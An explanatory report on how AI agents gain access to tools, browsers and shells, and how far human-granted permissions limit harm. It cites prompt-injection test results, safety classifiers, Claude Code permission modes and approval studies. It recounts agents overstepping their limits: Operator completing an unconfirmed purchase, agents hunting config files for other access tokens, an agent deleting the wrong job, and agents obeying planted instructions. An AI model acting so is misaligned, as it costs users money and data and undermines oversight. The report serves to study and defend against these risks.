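# Tool access for AI agents since 2025, and whether human-granted access still limits harm

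## What an AI agent can touch, and who decides

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, choosing actions and seeing their results as it works towards a goal. It acts through tools, which are software functions the model can call, such as "read file", "send email" or "click". For years most people used language models only as chatbots that answered questions, but since 2025 agents have routinely used web browsers, desktops, command lines and thousands of connected services, so how much damage they could do has become a practical question.

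On one reassuring view, a language model can do harm only through access that people gave it, and people who think the risk is too high can give it less. The model itself only produces text. When a file disappears or money leaves an account, another program deleted the file or moved the money. A person or organisation connected that program to the model and can disconnect it.

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude models, states that "The model never runs anything on its own." The model emits a structured request, and other code carries it out. This is an accurate description of the technical process. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) gives the extreme example of a trained model in cold storage, which cannot even chat until someone loads and runs it. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026)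 gives a more everyday example. ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user switches on a Drive tool, gives a browser tool the login details, or gives access tokens to a tool that runs code. Because all three routes lead to the same files, a user who switches off the Drive tool may forget about the browser tool.

Even a model with no tools can affect the world, because people act on what they read. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count a human who acts on a system's output among the system's channels of influence. Someone who believes that human-granted access limits harm can accept this, since a person who follows bad advice has still made a decision. Their view requires some human decision between the model's text and the harm. Whether there is one, and how recent or well informed it is, depends on the software in between.

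### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant which evenings are free next week, and the assistant has a tool for reading the user's calendar.

1. The application sends the model the user's message together with a list of tools. Each entry gives a name, a description and the form that a request must take. The model never receives the code behind the tool.
2. The model replies with a request: the name of the calendar tool and the dates to look up. So far this is only text, and nothing has happened outside the model.
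3. The application checks the request against its permissions. It may run the request at once, hold it until a person approves, or refuse it.
4. The tool runs, using a credential: a password, key, token or logged-in session that makes a service accept a request.
5. The result goes back to the model as more text. The model then makes another request or gives its answer.

The third step is optional. Anthropic's outline of the loop goes straight from receiving a request to running the tool, so a developer who wants a check has to add one. Anthropic also supplies a "tool runner" that executes tools automatically whenever Claude calls them. Some tools run without the developer's application. Anthropic runs web searches and some code on its own servers, and the model can go through several rounds of searching and reading, up to a set limit, before the application receives anything. For any one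 of those searches, the only human decision may have been to enable search.

The fourth step is also weak, because the service receiving a request sees a valid credential and usually has little else to judge it by. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), still a standard statement of the principles of access control, Saltzer and Schroeder required that a system check every access to every object for authority. They noted that this depends on a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request. When an agent works inside a user's logged-in session, the service lacks such a method, because the agent's requests look like the user's own. Shopping agents already raise this problem. According to Fortune (2026), a retailer may recognise the company that provides an agent without being able to identify the particular agent, and the records of a purchase may not connect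 the user's instructions with what the agent, the shop and the payment service did.

### What harm requires

An affordance is a resource or opportunity for affecting the world that is available to an AI system, such as an internet connection or a mailbox. A permission sets how the system may use an affordance and when a person must approve that use. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, illustrate the difference with a social media site. A system may be able to open the site and read posts without having permission to publish, or it may have permission to publish but no way to reach the site. An agent's action space is the full set of actions it can take, given its tools, permissions and credentials.

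Those terms describe the agent's surroundings, while "capability" and "propensity" describe the agent itself. A capability is something the agent could do, and a propensity is something it tends to do. A chatbot that could write abusive text but refuses to has the capability without the propensity, at least until a user finds a prompt that gets around the refusal.

An AI agent can generally do damage only if it is capable of the harmful action, something leads it to choose that action, and its affordances, permissions and credentials allow it. The agent doesn't have to be malicious. It may misread an instruction or follow a prompt injection, which is text placed in material the agent reads and written to pass for an instruction. As Stein explains, the underlying model determines the tendency to misbehave, and the available tools determine whether that tendency becomes a harmful action. The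 European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) makes the same division, treating capabilities, propensities and affordances as separate sources of risk that can act alone or in combination. It classes the *ability* to use tools as a capability and *access* to tools as an affordance.

If harm needs all of these at once, removing any one of them prevents it. Access is the easiest to remove, since nobody has to understand a model's internals to take away its mailbox. Stix and colleagues' wider case for limiting access starts from this point, and I think it is the best argument for the reassuring view.

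But an agent's access can grow. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish what a system can do with its present affordances from its "reachable capabilities", which also include what it could do with affordances it might later obtain from its current position. For example, GPT-4 may fail to add two six-digit numbers, but with a web browser it can open an online calculator. Stix and colleagues give a more worrying example, in which an AI system with access to cloud account creation and credential management could allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges.

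Saltzer and Schroeder had described the same problem with human users. To find out whether a user named O'Hara can access a file, they wrote, one has to check whether he has access now, whether he can change the rule that governs access, whether he can change who may change that rule, and so on. Someone who connects an agent to a service usually thinks only of the first check.

### Booking a table

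The same model becomes more dangerous as it is given more access. For example, suppose a user asks an assistant to book dinner for four. The assistant starts with text only, then gains read access to the user's calendar, and finally gets a browser with a saved payment card.

| Access | What the assistant could do wrongly | What stands in the way of harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text only | Recommend a restaurant that has closed; invent a telephone number; draft a message with the wrong date | The user has to read the answer and make the booking |
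| Calendar, read only | Propose an evening that is taken; mention a medical appointment in the draft message to the restaurant; follow an instruction that a stranger planted in an invitation | The user still sends the message, but the assistant has already read the private entries |
| Browser with saved card | Book the wrong night, or two restaurants at once; pay a deposit that the restaurant won't return; buy from another shop; type private details into a fraudulent page | Whatever limits and approval steps the software enforces, and the agent's own tendency to ask |

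The model has the same capabilities and propensities in every row, but an error about the date that causes a moment's irritation in the first row loses the user a deposit in the last. The calendar is mostly the cautious option, but other people can write invitations, so even read access lets outsiders put text in front of the agent. The browser makes this much worse because it gives the agent both access to the open web and tools to act with. Stein notes that an agent is more likely to encounter planted instructions on the open web, and that it can act on them only if it has tools to do so.

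The standard remedy is least privilege, the rule that a system gets only the access its task needs. In Saltzer and Schroeder's account, the rule's main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, so it is useful even when nobody distrusts the program. For the dinner booking, it might mean a tool that works with one reservation service and a card with a low spending limit. The drawback is that this assistant can't book a restaurant outside that service, which the assistant with the browser can do.

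### Three meanings of "human-granted"

Access can come from people in quite different ways, and the reassuring view trades on the most favourable of them.

Sometimes a person deliberately grants access for a specific task, as when a user connects a calendar so the assistant can find a free evening. The argument that human-granted access limits harm is strong here, because the person has considered this access for this use, knows it exists, and can revoke it. They may still misjudge the agent.

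In other cases, the access a user grants for one task also lets the agent do other things. In early 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, asked Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, to find cheap eggs. To search, it needed his logins for grocery delivery services. In his column, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, he writes that he didn't think at the time about the credit cards he had saved with those services. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, ran into a $20 minimum order, and switched to Instacart. Fowler walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase, which by AARP's account came to $31 for a dozen eggs.

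Fowler technically granted Operator the use of his card, and he could have removed the card beforehand. But he had only decided to let it search, and the ability to pay came with that permission.

The episode also shows that what looks like a permission may be only a trained tendency to ask. Stix and colleagues point out that OpenAI had trained Operator to ask for the user's consent before irreversible actions such as purchases. After the egg order, OpenAI said that the agent had fallen short of its safeguards and that the company was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". A checkout that stays locked until the user clicks is a permission, whereas training gives the agent only a propensity to ask. AARP reports that OpenAI trained ChatGPT's later agent mode to refuse bank transfers, which is useful but is also a propensity.

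People also leave access open by mistake. A developer forgets a key in a folder that the agent can read, or a supposedly closed network has a gap. Saltzer and Schroeder explained why such gaps last. If a system denies access by default, a mistake in granting it blocks a legitimate user, who soon complains. If a system allows access by default, a mistake in restricting it goes unnoticed, because normal use doesn't include trying routes that should be blocked. An agent that tries one route after another to finish a task may well try those too.

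This last kind of access is "human-granted" only in the sense that humans built the system. Nobody weighed the risk, and nobody can withdraw access they don't know about, so the access's human origin gives little reassurance that harm will be limited.

### Four questions for any incident

The user is often only the last of several people who gave an agent its access. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a study of how the law defines agentic AI, argues that developers' decisions about tool access, data permissions and the design of the execution loop determine the real risk of a deployed agent. It also argues that legal frameworks miss those decisions when they regulate a system's apparent "reasoning". An account of who gave the access should therefore name the person or organisation and say whether they gave it deliberately, as part of something larger, or by oversight.

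The agent had more access than its task required. Fowler wanted a price comparison, which needed little more than reading web pages, but the logged-in accounts also let the agent complete a purchase.

An agent can stay within what its credentials allow and still break its instructions. Operator did this when it bought the eggs. It used an account that Fowler had given it access to, and no service had reason to refuse the order. An agent that finds a key it was not given and uses it to enter a system outside its task has exceeded its access, and a spending rule in its instructions would not have prevented that.

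Withdrawing an agent's access prevents its next action but doesn't undo earlier ones. It can also be awkward in the middle of a task. Saltzer and Schroeder saw that cutting a user off from a sensitive file at once may cause severe disruption, while letting the user finish with it may be unacceptable. Some losses can be immediate and irreversible, and Stein gives cryptocurrency transfers as an example. Someone also has to notice a problem before anyone can intervene, and Fowler learned of the order from his credit card app after it had already been placed.

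## Agents that use browsers and desktops

Operator, the agent that bought Geoffrey Fowler's eggs, shopped on Instacart's ordinary website, with no special connection to the service. Developers call this kind of program a computer-use agent because it operates a browser or desktop by reading the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes. This method lets an agent use almost any software a person can use, but it also makes it much harder to grant only limited access.

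### The screenshot loop

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the announcement of the model behind Operator, sets out a loop of perception, reasoning and action. For a dinner booking it would run roughly like this:

1. The software around the model takes a picture of the screen and adds it to the model's context, which is the text and images the model works from.
2. The model compares the picture with the task and with earlier screenshots, and reasons in writing about what to do next. The restaurant's page is open, say, but the date field is still empty.
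3. The model names an action, such as a click at a certain point, a scroll or some typing. As with any tool call, this is still only text.
4. The software carries out the action with a virtual mouse and keyboard.
5. The page changes, the software takes a new picture, and the loop starts again. It stops when the model judges that it has finished or that it needs the user, for instance to enter a password.

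An agent that uses a browser or desktop has very few tools, and a list of them reveals almost nothing about what it can do. A click can open a menu or pay a deposit. A developer who builds an email tool can let the agent read messages but not send them. That restriction is hard to impose on an agent with a mouse, because the Send button is on the same screen as the messages.

Such an agent can use a website without the site's owner doing anything to support it. Programs have traditionally connected to a service through an API, an interface that the service's owner builds for other software, and the owner decides what the API offers and who gets a key. OpenAI presents skipping the API as the method's main advantage, because agents can then use the many programs that nobody would ever have adapted for them. But skipping the API also bypasses a point at which the owner could refuse access.

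The user's logins matter even more, because an agent working in the user's browser can use any account the user is signed in to, without receiving a password and without the user choosing the account from a list. After someone signs in to a website, the browser stores a small file that identifies the session and sends it with every later request, whether a person or an agent is controlling the browser.

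How much this covers depends on where the browser runs. Operator's browser ran on OpenAI's computers and wasn't signed in to any accounts at first, so Fowler had to add his grocery accounts himself. Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, runs on the user's own machine. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) reports that when a user asks Comet's built-in Assistant to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. Someone who uses Comet as their everyday browser has probably also signed in to their email there, which the Assistant doesn't need for shopping.

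### From research previews to Dots and Muse

In October 2024, Anthropic released a test version of "computer use" for developers, the first of these products from a major AI company. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, at first only for US subscribers to its expensive Pro plan. OpenAI then released ChatGPT agent, which took over Operator's functions, in July 2025 and a browser, Atlas, in October. Perplexity made its Comet browser widely available that month.

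These early agents were not very reliable. In a few small trials published by OpenAI, Operator's model made a shopping list in a to-do app in all ten attempts, but found a suitable house on a property site in only three of ten. The model did much better with specific instructions. It succeeded in eight of ten attempts when the user asked for a London concert hall and specified the exact hours and which part of the page to check, but in only three of ten when the request for the same hall was vaguer.

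Users of those products generally started each task themselves, but the personal agents of late 2026 also act unprompted. OpenAI unveiled its version, Dots, at its developer conference on 29 September 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*). Only Pro subscribers could use Dots until 2 December, when the company extended them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot may, for example, catch an unexpected rise in the user's internet bill and look for a better deal. It may also notice that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, check the shop's price-match policy and start a refund request once the user approves.

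A dot can catch a rise that the user didn't expect only if it looks at bills or messages without being asked. The user grants access once, for purposes that the agent will partly work out later. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reported that Dots can also sign in to websites through a password manager. OpenAI has enabled Dots by default for companies on the ChatGPT Enterprise plan, so the human decision there may be an administrator leaving the setting unchanged.

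Meta launched its rival agent, Muse, in September 2026. Less than two years after Operator's limited preview, OpenAI and Meta both offered consumers agents that can log in to websites and shop.

### What OSWorld measures

An agent with access to a computer can do little good or harm unless it can operate the interface. The best-known test of this skill is OSWorld, a benchmark that researchers at the University of Hong Kong's XLANG Lab released in April 2024. It has 361 tasks in its usual form. For each one, the agent receives an instruction and a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that runs Linux and has a live internet connection. Typical instructions are to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation or to fill the background of an image with green. When the agent stops, a script checks whether the machine is in the right state, regardless of how the agent got there. About 8% of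 the tasks are impossible by design, and the agent passes those by recognising that they can't be done.

Most of the tasks are short. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in its review of the benchmark that the median task takes six actions (clicks, text entries or keyboard commands). The college students who supplied the human baseline took a median of two minutes per task and got 72.4% right.

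Operator's model scored 38.1% on OSWorld in January 2025, up from a previous best of 22.0%. By July 2025 the agent CoACT-1 had reached 60.76%, according to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards*, a page that collects official results, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first at 86.0% as of August 2026, well above the students' score.

The comparison with humans is rough, because the students took the original test. In July 2025 the XLANG researchers corrected about 300 problems that outside users had reported, including instructions with several valid readings and scripts that rejected correct answers. Some tasks the students failed may have been faulty, and some of the models' later gains may have come from the repairs. Epoch AI found that the researchers had changed another 10% or so of the instructions since then. It also estimated that about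 10% of the tasks still had serious errors, and a similar share relied on live websites that can change at any time. If the error estimate still holds, scores can't rise much above 86%.

Epoch AI's other main criticism is that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, the window in which a user types commands, and that in another 30% an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and short programs. A high score may therefore reflect skill at coding as much as skill with a mouse. Epoch AI also saw some models download and use programming packages even though the models' developers had given them no tool for running code. These models could still run code because the desktop had a terminal and they had keyboard access.

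OSWorld also doesn't measure whether an agent asks before it acts. In one example that OpenAI published, the prompt gives the agent the computer's password and full authority to take any action, and includes the line "I won't be watching so please don't ask for confirmation." This is a sensible way to measure capability, but a high score doesn't show whether the agent will be careful when it works for a real user.

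XLANG Lab has since built a harder test, OSWorld 2.0, with 108 long tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI, and each task is graded on an average of about 27 checkpoints. The headline score is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score in July 2026, with 20.6% when allowed 500 steps. MyPCBench, which is closer to the situation of Dots and Muse, puts the agent on a desktop with a consistent user identity, a history and logged-in accounts. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.8 completed 62.0% of the 184 tasks in that test perfectly.

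The 20.6% is little reassurance about harm. Long tasks are hard because one mistake in an hour and a half of work spoils the result, whereas doing damage usually takes only a few steps. Forwarding a confidential message or ordering the wrong item is about as long as a median task in the original OSWorld. In early 2025, agents failed most short desktop tasks and would also have failed at many harmful ones, which gave users some protection. Very little of that protection was left by August 2026.

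### Instructions from someone who granted nothing

A competent agent with wide access may still be safe if it acts only on its user's wishes. Prompt injection undermines this by putting an attacker's instructions in material the agent reads. When an agent reads a web page or an email, the contents enter the same context as the user's request. The model has to distinguish the user's instructions from material it should only work on, and developers have no sure way to make it do so correctly. The attacker may be a seller, a reviewer or anyone who can send the user an email.

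This case complicates the idea that harm is limited by what people grant. The user had good reasons to give the agent access. But if an attacker tricks the agent, it will carry out the attacker's instructions with the user's credentials, even though the attacker has no access to the user's accounts.

For a long time, vendors published little that outsiders could use to judge how often such attacks work. In January 2025, OpenAI wrote that Operator's model had recognised all but one of the injections in an early internal red-teaming session, in which testers play the attackers. Outsiders can't calculate a rate from that without the number of attempts.

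A much more informative test dates from July 2026. Anthropic commissioned it from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, which it withheld from Anthropic, and ran each ten times, for 720 attempts per configuration. An attack counted as successful if, outside the test, it would have led to an irreversible and harmful action such as leaking sensitive data, committing financial fraud or phishing for credentials. The testers used two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and connected both to a browser through the same software.

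| Agent and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, with an automated check on each action | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models in Claude Code, without that check | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with an automated review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with full access | 19.03% |

Even with OpenAI's automated review, 42 of the 720 attempts succeeded against its model. The attacks worked more often in tasks that required the model to use a browser through screenshots.

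The results call for some caution because Anthropic paid for this test and its products came out best. The design was fairer than that may suggest, since the attackers had tuned their attacks against an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, and every model in the comparison faced them for the first time. A more serious limitation is that Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection and left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions. Anthropic therefore says the results measure the underlying model rather than a complete product. It also notes that OpenAI had released a new version of its automated review by the time the results appeared.

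Zero successes in 720 attempts doesn't show that the true success rate is zero. Even if all the attempts were independent, a true rate of 0.1% would produce that result about half the time, and ten tries at the same scenario are not independent. These attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas real attackers can keep adjusting an attack until it works on the current model. Once agents have millions of users, even a low success rate can still mean many successful attacks. An attack that succeeds 0.09% of the time works on about 90 of every 100,000 agents it reaches.

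The figures show that models differ enormously in how easily they are fooled, and that extra checks help. Going from full access to automated review cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by more than two thirds. But most of the gap between the two companies' agents was already there with the checks off, when both had broad freedom to act. In those runs, the model's tendency to ignore the planted instruction protected users, and limits on its access helped little.

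### What the vendors' limits stop

OpenAI launched Operator with several different kinds of protection. The simplest was a blocklist, which kept Operator from opening many gambling sites, adult sites, and drug and gun retailers. A blocklist works regardless of what the model tries to do or who instructed it. But it covers only the sites on the list, and a company can't block the shops and mailboxes that people bought the agent to use.

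For those, OpenAI relied on the model's trained habit of asking for confirmation, which failed with Fowler's eggs. When the model asks, this stops both honest mistakes and planted instructions, as long as the user reads the question. OpenAI's Wallet, which reached Plus subscribers in the United States in December 2026, lets users approve and complete purchases inside ChatGPT, as Ortiz describes. But it doesn't cover purchases elsewhere on the web, where a saved card may be one click away. A check on purchases also doesn't prevent leaks, since an agent can copy something from a private message into a web form without buying anything.

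Operator also had a "watch mode", which required the user to supervise it actively on particularly sensitive sites, such as email. Supervision can catch a leak as well as a wrong purchase, if the user is paying attention and understands what the agent is doing. But it takes time that the user had hoped to save by using an agent, and it's hard to see how it could work for an assistant that looks through bills while its owner is asleep.

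To counter prompt injection specifically, OpenAI added a second model that watched the screen and paused Operator when it detected suspicious content. The company said it could add newly discovered attack patterns to this monitor within hours. This shortens the time an attack remains useful, but the monitor protects the first people to encounter a new attack only if it can recognise the attack without an update.

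The newer agents try to keep passwords away from the model. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Meta's statement that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" because the agent uses them from secure storage without seeing them. If the storage works as Meta describes, a malicious page can't trick the agent into revealing a password. But it can still try to trick the agent into misusing the account once the agent has signed in, which for many purposes would serve an attacker just as well.

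### Amazon's refusal

The company that makes the agent sets all of these limits. Website owners may also want a say in what agents do on their sites, and Amazon's dispute with Perplexity has tested how much say they get.

PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* summarises the early stages of the dispute as Amazon's complaint describes them. On 19 August 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' private accounts. Amazon alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around it. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September. On 31 October, Amazon's lawyer demanded in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025) that Perplexity stop using Comet's agents to "covertly intrude" into the store. Amazon sued a few days later.

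The customers had given Comet's Assistant permission to use their Amazon accounts, but Amazon had refused it. Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, which prohibits accessing a protected computer without authorisation. In March 2026 the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, though she called the question close. She found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's authorisation even with the customers' permission, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. The order never took effect, because the courts suspended it during Perplexity's appeal.

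On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the injunction. The judges reasoned that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The browser on the customer's computer requests pages from Amazon, and the Assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity and gets instructions back. Amazon objected that Perplexity's servers are hardly passive when they direct what happens inside a customer's account, but the judges were not persuaded. In their view, the Assistant could not be the intruder either, because the law is about access by persons and "however advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They concluded that the customer is the one who accesses Amazon. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users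 to criminal charges.

The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling is narrow, as the judges wrote that they were not setting up a legal regime for AI agents and left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. The outcome might well be different for an agent whose maker's servers contacted Amazon directly. The judges added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access to its site through its terms of service. Website owners can therefore still refuse an agent that a customer has let in, but in a case like this one they probably can't treat the agent's maker as a hacker.

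On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Meta's shopping agent, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to shop on Amazon got a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating the terms they had agreed to. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, relying on contract law and accusing the company of having misled the appeals court. Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

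Amazon has commercial reasons for this. It complained to Business Insider that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. But its complaint that Muse doesn't identify itself describes a real problem for any website that tries to refuse agents. A site can turn away only the agents it can recognise, and an agent working through a customer's own browser and login can look very much like the customer.

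The appeals court's approach also creates a difficulty for users. In comments below McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, raises the possibility that if the customer is the one accessing Amazon, Amazon might bring its claims against the customer. The ruling attributes the access to a person, which fits the view that people remain in charge of what agents can reach. But that person may have typed only a one-sentence shopping request and never seen the pages the agent opened.

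## Coding agents with a command line, and how people approve their actions

Some of the models in Epoch AI's review reached a command line through the desktop, but coding agents get one from the start. A coding agent reads and edits code and runs commands, mostly through a shell, which is a text interface to the computer. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both released in 2025, are two of the main ones. A developer opens the agent in a project folder and types a request such as "fix the failing test". The agent then searches the files, changes some of them and runs the tests to check the result.

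### One tool that reaches everything

The shell is a single entry on an agent's list of tools, but it takes a line of text and runs it as a command, which can start any program on the machine with the user's rights. A command can copy a file, delete a folder, or download a program and start it. Developers also tend to keep credentials in configuration files or in settings that the shell can print, so that their own programs can reach databases and cloud services. The agent's commands normally run under the same user account and can read the same credentials.

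A user who lets an agent use the shell to fix a test has therefore usually also given it access to their other files, the network and every service whose key is on the machine. Like Fowler's saved card, most of this comes with the access the user meant to give.

Reading each command before it runs offers limited protection, because the text of a command may not show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a routine command to delete old build files and rebuild the program. What "clean" deletes depends on a file in the project. In one project it removes a folder that the next step recreates, and in another it deletes the source code and its whole history. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) makes the same point about `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

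Developers of coding agents can limit a shell in two ways. A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to limit what a command can reach once it runs, and an approval rule determines whether the command runs at all. OpenAI's Codex combines the two. By default, commands can write only to certain folders and can't use the network, and Codex has to ask before it goes beyond those limits. Claude Code also has a sandbox, but for its first year and a half it relied mainly on asking the user.

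### Claude Code's permission modes

A permission mode sets which actions Claude Code can take without asking. Anthropic's official guide, *permission modes*, describes several modes, which differ most in how they treat shell commands.

| Mode | What happens when the agent wants to run a shell command |
| --- | --- |
| Manual | Claude Code shows the command and waits for the user, unless the command only reads or a rule already allows it |
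| Accept edits | Common file commands run inside the project folder; most others wait for the user |
| Auto | A second model reviews the command and either lets it run or blocks it |
| Bypass permissions | The command runs at once, with a few exceptions |

Users can also add their own rules. If they don't want to keep confirming a command, they can choose "don't ask again" or write a rule in a settings file that always allows it. They can write other rules that block a command in every mode.

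Users turn on the bypass mode with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Anthropic advises using it only in an isolated environment without internet access, and the first time someone starts it, Claude Code displays a warning and a prompt to accept responsibility. Claude Code still intervenes when it recognises a command that would delete the user's whole home folder. Anthropic has since added a setting that removes this safeguard, with a name that includes the words "even more dangerously skip permissions".

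Anthropic launched auto mode as a test version in March 2026. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that only read, and edits to files inside the project, mostly go ahead without review. Most shell commands go to a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked. The classifier first makes a quick decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it would block the command, it reasons at length and decides again.

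The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. The agent therefore can't use its explanations to persuade the classifier, and instructions planted in those files or pages can't reach the classifier directly. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

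Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to catch honest mistakes and excessive eagerness. In one example adapted from the company's internal incident log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. In another, a user asked an agent to cancel a job, and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The shell allowed both actions, and neither agent was working for an attacker.

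On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Newer versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan, except for organisations that use its configuration for US health-privacy law. Many users now have a classifier reviewing commands because Anthropic chose that setting for them.

### Why "any Python command" means any command

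A developer who keeps having to confirm small Python scripts might add the rule `Bash(python:*)`, which lets Claude Code run any command that begins with "python" without asking. The developer may think they have approved one program and that everything else still needs their approval.

But Python is a general-purpose programming language, and an agent can write a few lines of it that delete a folder, read a stored key, send that key to a server, or start a new shell and run any command in it. Claude Code will still ask before it runs the standard delete command, but that no longer protects the files, because a short Python script can delete them too. If the user refuses one command, the agent may write a script as the next way to finish the task, without intending to evade the rule.

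Anthropic treats such a broad rule as permission to run arbitrary code. Claude Code suspends it in auto mode because it would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier. Narrow rules, such as one that allows only `npm test`, still apply. Even that rule allows more than it appears to, because `npm test` runs whatever the project's files define as its test, and the agent can usually edit those files.

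These broad rules are common. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It also found that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any code in Python or a similar language. If those are shares of all active users, as their sum suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule in effect let the agent run any shell command.

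OpenAI saw the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that "a sizable minority" of internal users allowed every command starting with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that launches a second copy of Codex with its checks turned off.

### How people supervise a coding agent

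Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) looked at how supervision changes as people gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Auto mode had not launched yet, so generally no second model reviewed the commands either.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step.

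That is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence of a safety check. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic does not list stopping a dangerous action among the common reasons, though some of the corrections may have done that. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks. And a person can interrupt a deletion only if they notice it in time, which is difficult when the agent needs no approval and a command takes a fraction of a second.

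The same Anthropic study found that the longest turns were getting longer. The length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. The median stayed near 45 seconds, so most use still consisted of short exchanges, but a small group of users left the agent to work alone for most of an hour.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and found that each user prompt led to around ten actions on average. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Permission prompts mostly concern decisions about how to do the work, which people had largely left to the agent.

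In data that Anthropic published in August 2026, users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. This may be partly because a plan is about what the user wants, in words they can judge, and rejecting it is an ordinary way to ask for changes. A prompt about a single command interrupts the work and may be hard to understand.

By then many people had stopped seeing some or all of the prompts. In the same data, 62% of users had at some point either used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure combines people who waived approval for one harmless command with people who waived it for everything. The share of interactive sessions that began in bypass mode, 25%, is less ambiguous.

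The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that users were careless, because most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex approves about 99% of the requests it reviews, yet in tests it denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Testing whether people check commands requires showing them a dangerous one and seeing what they do.

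### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran a controlled study of whether people approve dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they worked in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study was about. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

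The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 cases (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that testers had approved, and allowed six that testers had stopped.

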